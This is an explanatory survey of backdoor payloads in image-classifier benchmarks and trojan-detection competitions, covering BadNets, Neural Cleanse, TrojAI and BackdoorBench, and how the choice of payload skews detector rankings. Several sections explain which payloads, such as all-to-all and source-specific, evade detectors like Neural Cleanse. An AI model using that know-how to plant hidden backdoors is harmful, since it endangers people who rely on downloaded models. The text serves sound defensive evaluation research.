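# All-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific payloads in backdoor benchmarks and trojan-detection competitions

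## What a payload is and how it enters a benchmark score

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour trained into such a model that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors mainly endanger people who download a trained model or pay somebody else to train one. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to detect or remove backdoors, and they compare these defences on benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks or of backdoored models. Benchmarks differ in which inputs the backdoor affects and which classes the model then assigns to them, and a headline score does not show this difference.

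In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker adds a few extra images of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit sign". A self-driving car that relies on the resulting model could then run a stop sign with a sticky note on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this in *BadNets* by putting a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. Their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

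The yellow square is the trigger. The payload is the rule that determines which label the model assigns to a triggered input, given what the input really shows. "Stop signs become speed-limit signs" is one such rule. With the same trigger, the attacker could instead have trained the model to read every sign with the square as a speed-limit sign, or each kind of sign as the next kind on the list. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) uses "payload" in this sense, for the association between trigger and target label that training creates.

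### The payload as a map

For N classes numbered from 0 to N−1, a payload is a function π that maps the true class y of an input to the label π(y) that the attacker wants when the trigger is present. If π(y) = y, the trigger has no effect on class y. A perfect backdoor in a model f satisfies f(T(x)) = π(y) for every input x of class y, where T(x) is x with the trigger added.

- **All-to-one:** π(y) = t for every class y, where t is a single target label.
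- **All-to-all:** every class moves, and each goes to a different label. The usual choice is π(y) = (y + 1) mod N, which sends each class to the next and the last class back to the first.
- **Source-specific:** π(s) = t for one or a few chosen source classes s, and π(y) = y for the rest.

Many payloads fall between all-to-one and all-to-all. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts payloads by the number of distinct targets, X, so that X = 1 is all-to-one and X = N, the number of classes, is all-to-all. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), which presents a detector of the same name, represents a payload as a set of (source, target) pairs in which no class is its own target and no source class appears in more than one pair. The second condition is included because one trigger cannot reliably make a model give the same stop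 sign two different labels.

A model with several triggers needs a map for each trigger. Some attacks do not fit the notation. *Marksman Backdoor* describes an attacker who can choose any target label at attack time by varying the trigger. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) includes a variant that gives each poisoned training image a random label.

Papers use different names for the same payloads. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls all-to-one payloads "universal", and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the US government's TrojAI detection programme, calls them "global". Other terms for all-to-one are "source-agnostic" in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), "class-agnostic" in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) and "input-agnostic"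 in *STRIP* (2019). Source-specific backdoors are also called "label-specific", "class-specific", "class-conditional", "partial" and "one-to-one". "One-to-one" can confuse readers with mathematical training, because here it means one source class and one target class, while in the mathematical sense the all-to-all shift is one-to-one.

All-to-one, whatever it is called, has dominated. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* noted in 2020 that most attacks and defences were of this kind. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* made the same observation about defences in 2022, as did Wang and colleagues in 2025.

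A trained network only approximates the map the attacker intends. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) uses "collateral damage" for cases where the attacker trains the model to misclassify one source class but the trigger also works on other classes. To prevent this, the attacker can add triggered images from those other classes to the training data with their correct labels. In the attack in *Demon in the Variant*, such images made up 0.1% of the training data, and mislabelled images from the source class made up 2%. The resulting model assigned the target label to 97% of triggered source-class images, but also to 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI organisers often took the same precaution. Without it, a model that a benchmark lists as source-specific may behave partly like an all-to-one model, and a detector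 that works only on all-to-one backdoors may get credit for detecting it.

### How many payloads there are

| Family of payloads | Count for N classes | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | N | 10 |
| One source class, one target class | N(N−1) | 90 |
| One target, any non-empty set of source classes | N(2^(N−1) − 1) | 5,110 |
| Every class moves, no two to the same label | nearest integer to N!/e | 1,334,961 |
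| Every class moves, to any other label | (N−1)^N | 3,486,784,401 |

The third row includes the first two as special cases, since the set of source classes can be a single class or every class except the target. The count in the last row follows from each of the N classes being mapped independently to one of the N−1 other labels. This row excludes all-to-one maps because they leave the target class's label unchanged.

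A benchmark that includes all-to-all normally tests only one of the roughly 3.5 billion maps in that row, the shift by one. This choice matters because the maps do not all behave alike. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes together and sent each group to a target far from it in the network's internal representation. On standard image datasets, this raised the success rate of attacks with several targets by up to 28% over the usual mappings. The shift by one ignores which classes resemble each other, so a defence that stops it may have stopped a fairly weak map.

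However, there is less variety than these large numbers suggest. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors* points out that an all-to-all backdoor breaks down into N attacks that share a trigger, each with its own source and target. Each of the 3.5 billion maps therefore combines pairs drawn from the same 90. A detector that could examine each pair reliably would work regardless of how the attacker had combined them, though it would need N(N−1) searches where an all-to-one detector needs N.

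### Two kinds of benchmark

One kind of benchmark is a table of attacks against defences. Its builders implement many attacks and defences, train a model under each attack, apply each defence and record how much of the backdoor remains. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairs by varying the dataset, the network architecture and the share of poisoned training data. The payload in such a benchmark is a setting in the code that stamps the trigger on an image and changes its label, so anybody with enough computing time can change the labelling rule and rerun the experiment. Payload coverage (which payloads a benchmark contains, and in what shares) therefore depends on what its builders chose to run and publish.

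The other kind is a collection of finished models, some clean and some backdoored. Contestants write a model scanner, a program that takes a trained model and returns the probability that it contains a backdoor. TrojAI is the largest example in this literature. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and released them in rounds. A typical round had a public training set, a test set that stayed on NIST's machines, and a holdout set to check whether contestants had tuned their scanners too closely to the test set. The image round of August 2020 had 1,104 training models, 144 test models and 144 holdout models. According to NIST's *image classification aug2020*, each was a complete classifier that sorted synthetic street signs into 5 to 25 classes. In this kind of benchmark, the organisers fix the payloads when they train the models, so a contestant who wants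 to test a scanner on another payload has to train new models.

### Attack success rate, AUROC and cross-entropy

Attack-against-defence tables mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from the intended source classes that receive the intended target label. A good defence pushes it towards zero without costing much accuracy on clean inputs. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives a general formula:

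ASR = average over triggered test inputs x of 1[ f(T(x)) = y_atk(x) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model's output matches the attacker's target y_atk(x), and 0 otherwise. Because the target can depend on the input, the formula applies to any payload if we set y_atk(x) = π(y).

The ASR depends on which inputs are included in the average. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) counts only images whose true class is not the target. If a benchmark with ten classes of equal size also counted target-class images, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, because it would label those images correctly. For source-specific payloads, including too many classes can make the ASR too low. If the trigger always works on its one source class, and only there, averaging over all nine non-target classes gives an ASR of 11%, even though the attack fully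 succeeded. The definition above therefore counts only inputs from the intended source classes.

The ASR can fall without the model giving the right answer, so Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. TrojAI's rounds on removing backdoors used a score called fidelity, which multiplies the fraction of the ASR that a method eliminates by the fraction of the model's original accuracy that remains.

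Model scanners need different measures because they output a probability for each model. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

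Cross-entropy loss also depends on how confident the scanner was. For each model the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the scanner gave to the correct answer, and the benchmark averages this over all models. A scanner that always answers one half scores ln 2, or about 0.69, so a score above 0.69 is worse than having no information. If a scanner gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, the loss for that model is 2.3. At 0.999 the loss is 6.9, and at exactly 1 it is infinite.

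AUROC and cross-entropy can disagree badly. A scanner that gave 0.51 to every backdoored model and 0.49 to every clean one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but a cross-entropy of 0.67, barely better than the constant guess. TrojAI first ranked contestants by cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their effort calibrating probabilities and learned to clip extreme values to avoid the penalty, so the programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists a team called trojaicy with a cross-entropy of about 0.40 and an AUROC of about 0.895.

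None of these measures is defined in terms of the payload. NIST warns in its guide to the leaderboard that the cross-entropy values describe a detector's performance on the dataset in question and do not indicate its general quality.

### How payload shares set the score

Suppose a share w₁ of the backdoored models in a benchmark have one payload, a share w₂ another, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. At a fixed threshold, a detector flags a fraction r₁ of the models with the first payload, r₂ of those with the second, and so on. The overall detection rate is

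r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

This holds because the flagged models of each type add up to the total number of flagged models, and dividing by the number of backdoored models turns the counts into shares and rates.

AUROC follows the same formula. A randomly drawn backdoored model has the first payload with probability w₁, and its chance of outscoring a random clean model is then the AUROC for that payload alone. Averaging over payloads, weighted by their probabilities, gives the AUROC of the whole benchmark. This requires the same clean models for every payload. If an organiser trains each payload's models in a separate round, with separate clean models, the pooled AUROC also compares backdoored models from one round with clean models from another, and the formula no longer holds.

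A payload with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the detector's score is the same whether it catches every model with that payload or none.

In this invented example, two detectors raise equally few false alarms on clean models. The figures are the percentages of backdoored models each one catches.

| | All-to-one | All-to-all | Source-specific | Score, all-to-one only | Score, even mix |
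|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95 | 30 | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| Detector B | 85 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 80 |

Detector A wins by 95 to 85 on a benchmark of all-to-one backdoors but loses by 55 to 80 on an even mix of the three payloads. Both results are correct, since only the mix of payloads has changed. If all-to-all and source-specific models are equally common, A stays ahead only while all-to-one models make up more than about 81% of the backdoored models. A benchmark could therefore report that it covers all three payloads and still rank A first, because it includes only a few all-to-all and source-specific models.

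Such a reversal occurred when Xiang and colleagues tested UMD against K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' scanner, on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. K-Arm detected all of the all-to-one models and UMD detected 90% of them. Averaged equally over all-to-one and four other payloads, K-Arm's detection rate was 74% and UMD's was 91%. By the same calculation as before, K-Arm would lead on any mix with more than about 70% all-to-one models, if the other four payloads split the rest equally.

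The comparison is limited because UMD's developers ran it and tested only 20 models per payload, so K-Arm's lead on all-to-one is just two models. The two detectors were also set up differently. The experimenters used models whose status they knew to set K-Arm's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate across all their datasets, while UMD used no such models and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 models. But K-Arm's decline is clear without comparing it to UMD. With the same triggers and dataset, K-Arm caught 20 of 20 all-to-one models and 9 of 20 models in which the attacker had reassigned all ten classes at random.

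## BadNets and Neural Cleanse: how one target label became the usual test

The BadNets paper tested source-specific, all-to-all and random payloads, but no all-to-one attack. Two years later, the paper on Neural Cleanse, the best-known early detector, defined a backdoor as having a single target label and based the detector's search on that definition. Later papers tested their own attacks and defences against Neural Cleanse, and most also used its single-target payload.

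### The payloads in BadNets

Gu and colleagues ran their first experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies and labelled them according to the payload. They then trained an ordinary network on the original images and the triggered copies together.

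BadNets tested a "single target attack", in which triggered images of digit i were labeled as digit j, for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. With the one-pixel trigger, the networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images, and the highest failure rate came from the attack that relabeled 1s as 5s. Error on clean images was at most 0.17% above that of a network trained without the backdoor.

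BadNets also tested an all-to-all attack, which made the network label each triggered digit as the next one. The network failed to give the attacker's label on an average of 0.56% of triggered images, so the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The hardest digit, 9, had an error of 0.99%. On clean images, the backdoored network had a slightly lower error than a network without the backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%).

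The traffic-sign experiments in BadNets used a network that finds signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The source-specific attack, which made the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs, succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as the trigger, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a picture of a flower. A second attack gave each triggered sign a randomly chosen wrong label to make the network unreliable. On signs with the yellow square, the backdoored network classified 1.3% correctly, compared with 82% for a network without the backdoor.

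BadNets therefore covered two of the three main payloads, all-to-all and source-specific, but not all-to-one. For the source-specific attacks, Gu and colleagues report the trigger's effect only on the source digit, and they do not describe adding triggered images of other digits with correct labels. Some of the 90 models may have classified other triggered digits as the target too.

The same group's defence, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), was also tested on more than single-target attacks. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. In the worst targeted case, a speech recogniser, it cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 2%. Against an untargeted attack on traffic signs, which succeeds whenever the network misclassifies the sign, it cut the rate only from 99% to 29%. The two experiments used different data and networks, so the payload may not explain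 the gap.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for detecting backdoors that needs only the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images, not the poisoned training data. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as sending arbitrary inputs to "the same specific target label". They describe BadNets in the same way, with the attacker picking one target label, stamping the trigger on random training images and giving all of them that label. They then cite BadNets' success rate of over 99% on MNIST, but Gu and colleagues had obtained that rate with source-specific and all-to-all payloads.

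The detector relies on the shortcut that an all-to-one backdoor creates. In a clean model, a pattern that makes the model classify every image as a 7 has to cover a lot of the image. If the model has a backdoor with target 7, the attacker's trigger already does this, and it is usually small. The smallest pattern that sends all images to the target is therefore at most as large as the trigger, while the other labels should need much larger patterns.

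Neural Cleanse turns this into a test in three steps.

1. **Search for a trigger for one label t.** The search looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so a pixel with mask value 1 takes its colour entirely from the pattern. Over the clean images, an optimiser minimises

   ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model f labels the triggered images as t. The second is the sum of the mask values (the L1 norm), roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts λ during optimization so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

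2. **Repeat the search for every label.** A model with N classes yields N candidate triggers, each with a size |m|.

3. **Look for an unusually small trigger.** The method takes the median of the N sizes, then the median distance of the sizes from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each label gets an anomaly index:

   index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

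Suppose the ten triggers recovered from a digit classifier have sizes 12, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. The median is 70 and the MAD is 15. The smallest trigger has an index of 58 / 22.2, or about 2.6, so the method flags its label. The next smallest has an index of only 0.9.

This procedure makes two assumptions about the payload. The first, in step 1, is that one small trigger works on images of every class. A trigger that affects only stop signs does not help the search move images of other classes to the target label, so that label may need a mask as large as any other label's. The same is true of every label in an all-to-all shift, because the trigger moves images from only one class to each label.

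Step 3 assumes that few labels are targets. Wang, Yao and colleagues say they expect most labels to be uninfected because an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to put many backdoors in one model. An all-to-all payload also breaks this assumption, although it needs only one trigger. *MM-BD* (2022), which presents a detector based on a different per-class statistic, discusses all-to-all attacks under its limitations because they make every class a target and so influence all the statistics.

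### What Neural Cleanse detected

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six infected models. They trained four themselves: a digit classifier on MNIST, a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (the GTSRB dataset) and two face recognisers, for 65 and 1,283 people. Each of these four had one randomly chosen target label, and the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two models were face recognisers for 2,622 people, which the developers of an earlier method, Trojan Attack, had already infected. All six backdoors worked on more than 97% of triggered images.

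Every infected model had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. In four of the six infected models, the method flagged only the true target label. In the other two, it also flagged uninfected labels, 23 in the 1,283-person model and one in a Trojan Attack model. To remove a backdoor, the researchers put the recovered trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the model briefly. This cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

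These are good results on a small set of models, all with the payload that the method assumes. The paper then tests some cases that depart from this assumption.

In the first of these, the researchers put several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target label. Each backdoor is all-to-one on its own, so the search in step 1 should still work and only the outlier test might fail. The method could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 out of 65 in the smaller face recogniser and 375 out of 1,283 in the larger one. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult beyond 8 infected labels out of 43.

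Infecting more labels in the invented example raises the MAD. If two more labels are infected and their trigger sizes fall from 50 and 55 to 13 and 14, the smallest trigger's index drops from 2.6 to 2.2. If a fourth label is then infected and its trigger size falls from 60 to 15, the index drops to 1.7 and the method flags nothing, even though the four small triggers are still well below the other six in size.

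The searches still recovered the right trigger for every infected label. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye, or skip detection and retrain against all of them. When they infected all 43 traffic-sign labels, this retraining reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. However, they did not test an all-to-all payload, where one trigger leads to many targets and the search might recover the wrong triggers.

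They did test a source-specific backdoor, which they call "partial". For this they changed step 1 to run the optimiser on each pair of source and target labels, using only images of the source class. The outlier test compares the sizes across all pairs. They tried this on one MNIST model with one infected pair and report that detection and removal both succeeded, but give no figures.

The drawback is computing time, which grows by a factor of about N. For the 1,283-person face recogniser, one search took 14.6 seconds on average and a full scan took 5.2 hours. If a search for a pair took as long as a search for a label, scanning all 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months on the same hardware. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer algorithm that would reduce the extra factor from N to log N, but leave detailed evaluation to future work. Even the all-to-one search can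 be slow. Shen and colleagues needed more than 55 hours to run it on a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

Searching over pairs of classes should also help detect all-to-all backdoors. In a ten-class model, a backdoor that shifts each label by one affects only 10 of the 90 source-target pairs, so the other 80 can serve as a comparison. But Shen and colleagues point out that a clean model can also have small triggers between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so searching over pairs creates more chances for a false alarm.

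### Where later papers put the other payloads

*TABOR* (2019) presented a detector meant to improve on Neural Cleanse, and tested both on a wider range of triggers. Its main experiments used 40 infected models, with two trigger shapes in several positions and sizes. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but all 40 models had a single target label, class 33 on traffic signs or class 1 on ImageNet. The closest the paper came to another payload was a set of models with two triggers, which led either to two different targets or to the same one. It reported no all-to-all or source-specific tests, although its opening example was an attacker who makes a model misclassify stop signs with sticky notes as 60 mph signs.

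Two well-known attack papers report their all-to-all results outside the main text. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Its main text uses the "common single-target attack", and the all-to-all results are in the supplement. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces visible patches with a slight warping of the whole image. Its main text is also all-to-one, with all-to-all results in an appendix. Neither paper tests a source-specific payload.

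By 2020 the meaning of "single target" had changed. Gu and colleagues used it for an attack that turned one digit into one other digit, but in the 2020 paper it means that every class goes to the same label. *WaNet* credits BadNets with two tests, all-to-one and all-to-all, but of these, Gu and colleagues ran only all-to-all. Anyone who learned about BadNets from these later descriptions would think all-to-one was the original test.

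In both papers, Nguyen and Tran repeated their defence tests on the all-to-all models and found that Neural Cleanse did not detect them. This is weak evidence that the new triggers are hard to find, because an all-to-all payload breaks the assumptions of Neural Cleanse whatever the trigger. Its failure on their all-to-one models is much better evidence.

All-to-all did appear in the main text of some later work, such as *BAN* (2024), a paper on a defence that examines neurons directly.

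### Reasons for using one target label

Few of these papers argue for using the all-to-one attack. Nguyen and Tran, for example, simply call it common. But the literature contains several possible justifications, mostly mentioned in passing.

Simplicity is one reason all-to-one became the usual test. It is a poor reason for an attacker to leave out all-to-all, since Nguyen and Tran describe the change as "a small modification" that replaces the fixed target label with y + 1 in training and evaluation. Source-specific attacks take more work, because the attacker also has to stop the trigger from affecting other classes. Simplicity matters most to defenders, who have far fewer searches to run against an all-to-one backdoor. That justifies building an all-to-one detector first, but not testing it only on all-to-one backdoors.

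A better reason to use the all-to-one payload is comparison with earlier work. Two defences are easier to compare if they are tested against the same attack, and Nguyen and Tran chose their datasets partly to make their results comparable with previous papers. But this only justifies including all-to-one results, and a paper can report other payloads as well. Gu and colleagues had also published all-to-all results on MNIST in 2017, so later all-to-all results could be compared with earlier work too.

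Some researchers have also doubted that attacks with several targets work well enough to matter. Wang, Tian and colleagues say people often assume these attacks have low success rates. *Impart* (2024), which proposes a new all-to-all attack, calls the existing results unsatisfactory because three earlier attacks reached only about 94% on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Tran's two papers allow a direct comparison. The last column gives the all-to-all model's accuracy on clean images, and all figures are percentages.

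| Attack and dataset | ASR, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-all | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.54 | 98.47 | 99.46 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 99.32 | 93.16 | 94.49 |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 99.84 | 98.13 | 98.93 |
| WaNet, MNIST | 99.86 | 95.90 | 99.44 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.55 | 93.36 | 94.43 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.78 | 98.31 | 99.39 |
| WaNet, CelebA (faces) | 99.33 | 78.58 | 78.73 |

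The all-to-all success rate is lower in every row, but it mostly follows the model's clean accuracy. An all-to-one attack only requires the model to detect the trigger, while an all-to-all attack also requires it to recognise the true class, because the target is the label after it. If the model misclassifies a cat as a dog, it will probably give the label after "dog", and the attack fails on that image. On CelebA the attack success rate fell by more than 20 points but was still within 0.2 points of the clean accuracy. Except for WaNet on MNIST, the gap is never more than 1.4 points, so the backdoor itself was working almost perfectly.

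This does not explain every weak result. Wang, Tian and colleagues chose better targets and raised success rates by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on CIFAR-100 and 14.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. On the last two datasets, which have many more classes than CIFAR-10, part of the shortfall probably comes from the choice of map.

The remaining argument for testing defences against all-to-one attacks first is that they are the strongest. Wang, Yao and colleagues call source-specific backdoors "less powerful", which is true in the sense that the trigger controls fewer inputs. If a face recogniser controls entry to a building, for example, a sticker that lets anybody in is worse than one that works for a single person.

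But an attack that controls more inputs can be easier to detect. Neural Cleanse finds all-to-one backdoors because the trigger works on every class. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, calls all-to-all attacks more serious than all-to-one because they can get past many defences that look for a target label. Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that their methods would work poorly against source-specific backdoors, and that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes to avoid detection.

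## BackdoorBench, TrojanZoo and other open toolkits

Open toolkits provide code for many attacks and defences, and some come with published results, so their default settings affect which payloads researchers test. BackdoorBench, with more than 11,000 published results, uses an all-to-one payload with class 0 as the target. Its code also offers an all-to-all payload, but the published runs do not use it.

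### What BackdoorBench ran

When Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022, it had 8 attacks and 9 defences. They ran each attack against each defence and once with no defence, which makes 80 pairings. They repeated these for every combination of four datasets, five network architectures and five poisoning ratios (the share of training images that the attacker changes) from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 8,000 evaluations, 800 of them without a defence.

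Wu and colleagues published an expanded version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025. Its 11,492 evaluations span five poisoning ratios, four datasets and four architectures, but cover only 12 of its 20 attacks and 16 of its 32 defences. Testing every combination of these would take 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 evaluations, so about a quarter are missing.

Part of the gap is probably unavoidable. Three of the defences need batch normalisation layers, which two of the four architectures lack. Some attacks poison only images of the target class, so they cannot reach a poisoning ratio of 5% or 10% on CIFAR-100, where each of the 100 classes makes up 1% of the training data.

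The runs were also done before some of the attacks were added to the code. In January 2024, when the code had 16 attacks, Wu and colleagues reported 11,492 evaluations of 12 attacks against 16 defences. The journal version adds Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman to the code but gives the same totals, so these four almost certainly have no published results.

This matters because two of the four attacks change the payload: TaCT, the source-specific attack from *Demon in the Variant*, and *Marksman Backdoor*, which lets the attacker pick any target label at attack time. In November 2025 BackdoorBench's GitHub page still listed 16 attacks, none of them among the four. It did list SCAn, the defence from the same paper as TaCT.

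### The payload in the runs and in the code

The settings for the 2022 runs are in a supplement. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, give the attack target as "all-to-one with class 0" in the general settings for every attack. In CIFAR-10, class 0 is airplanes, so a successful attack makes the model label every triggered bird, frog and truck as an airplane. All eight attacks had this payload:

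| Attack | Trigger | Differs between images? | Poisoned training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner | No | Relabelled as class 0 |
| Blended | Faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | No | Relabelled as class 0 |
| LC (label-consistent) | Small patches at the corners | No | Class 0 only, labels unchanged |
| SIG | Wave pattern over the whole image | No | Class 0 only, labels unchanged |
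| LF (low frequency) | Smooth pattern over the whole image | No | Relabelled as class 0 |
| SSBA | Text string that a neural network hides in the image | Yes | Relabelled as class 0 |
| Input-aware | Pattern that a second network generates for each image | Yes | Relabelled as class 0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | Yes | Relabelled as class 0 |

The two attacks that leave the labels unchanged are still all-to-one. The attacker puts the trigger on images of airplanes, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. The model learns to associate the trigger with the airplane class, so it classifies a truck with the trigger as an airplane.

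The "target type" heading in BackdoorBench's classification records whether an attack leaves the training labels correct, not which payload it uses. Wu and colleagues say that the way an attack modifies labels deserves attention, and they mention the all-to-all version of BadNets as an example. But none of the ten analyses in the journal version varies the payload. They vary the choice of images to poison, the poisoning ratio, the strength and position of the trigger, the architecture and several other settings. The paper's explanation of why models learn backdoors quickly assumes that all poisoned images go to the same class.

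The code allows more than this. BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack*, a tutorial for users, describes these steps:

1. Choose one function that adds the trigger to an image and a separate function that changes the label.
2. Use the label function to select the training images to poison, up to a chosen number or share.
3. Build a set of triggered test images in the same way, leaving out images of the target class.
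4. Train the model on the clean and poisoned images together, and save it for the defences.

According to the tutorial, label functions for all-to-one and all-to-all attacks already exist, and users can add their own. The reference page for the BadNets code, BackdoorBench's *attack.BadNet*, lists one parameter for the type of label change and another for the target class in an all-to-one attack, so a user can switch BadNets to all-to-all by changing a setting.

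The switch is more useful for some attacks than others. BackdoorBench's *attack.LabelConsistent* lists the same two parameters because its code builds on that of BadNets. But this attack keeps every label correct, so relabelling images as the next class would defeat its purpose. A source-specific payload needs a new label function and usually correctly labelled images from other classes that contain the trigger.

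People who download trained models from the BackdoorBench website instead of running the code cannot choose the payload. They can select a model by dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning ratio. Anyone who wants to test a defence on all-to-all models has to train them first.

### Many triggers, one payload

In the notation f(T(x)) = π(y), BackdoorBench's attacks use diverse functions T to add the trigger, but they all use the same payload π.

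SSBA, short for "sample-specific backdoor attack", changes different pixels in every image, so a defence that looks for one fixed pattern may miss it. In BackdoorBench's runs, however, the target is class 0 for every image with an SSBA trigger, just as it is for images with the white square in BadNets. Some papers also use "SSBA" for source-specific backdoor attacks, in which the trigger affects only images from certain classes.

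Each trigger in Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack should work only on its own image, and their experiment shows that this can still hold with an all-to-all payload, where images go to many different targets. When they put triggers on images other than their own, the all-to-all models still classified 94.3% of these images correctly on MNIST, 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on GTSRB.

Other researchers have varied the payload while keeping existing triggers. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, a study of several attackers poisoning the same dataset, treats the label change as separate from the trigger and combines triggers with all-to-one, all-to-all and random labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues used only the trigger patterns from earlier attacks and added their own target mappings, because the original attacks supported only all-to-one or all-to-all.

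Varied triggers are still useful. Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small triggers, so a picture blended over the whole image is a harder test than a small white square, whatever the payload. In the journal version of BackdoorBench, most defences do well against BadNets, but many do badly against Blended on all four datasets. The two attacks have the same payload, so a benchmark with only the white square would have missed this weakness.

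### What the ranking of defences supports

Wu and colleagues rate each defence against each attack with the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by 2 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. The journal version introduces a "robust improvement rate", which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy, so a defence gets credit only when the model classifies triggered images correctly.

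These scores let readers compare how well defences remove all-to-one backdoors under the same conditions, but the ranking changes with the architecture and dataset. In the 2022 results, most defences failed to remove backdoors from two of the five architectures. The exception was adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. On a third architecture, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images worked best. ANP did well against all the attacks on CIFAR-10, as did anti-backdoor learning (ABL) on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

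The poisoning ratio alone can determine whether a defense fails completely or succeeds. ABL picks out the training images that the model learns fastest, assuming they are poisoned, and then makes the model unlearn them. On CIFAR-10 it picks 500 images. When Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack, all 500 were poisoned at a 10% poisoning ratio but none were at 5%, so at the lower ratio ABL had nothing useful to unlearn.

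The 2022 evaluations each used a single random seed. When the researchers repeated some of them with five seeds, Neural Cleanse's results varied widely between runs because its detection step sometimes missed the backdoor. A small difference between two defences in one cell of the results may therefore be due to chance.

All this variation occurred with one payload. It would be surprising if the order of the defences depended on the architecture, the dataset and the poisoning ratio but not on the payload, especially because several defences make assumptions about the payload. Of the nine defences in the 2022 version, at least five look for something that an all-to-one payload makes easier to find:

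- **Neural Cleanse** looks for a shortcut from many source classes to one target.
- **Activation clustering** expects the images with the target label to form two groups inside the network, one clean and one poisoned, while the images in every other class form one group.
- **Spectral signatures** looks for a statistical difference between the clean and poisoned images that share a label.
- **ABL** expects the model to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones.
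- **Decoupling-based defence (DBD)** expects poisoned images from different classes to gather together inside the network.

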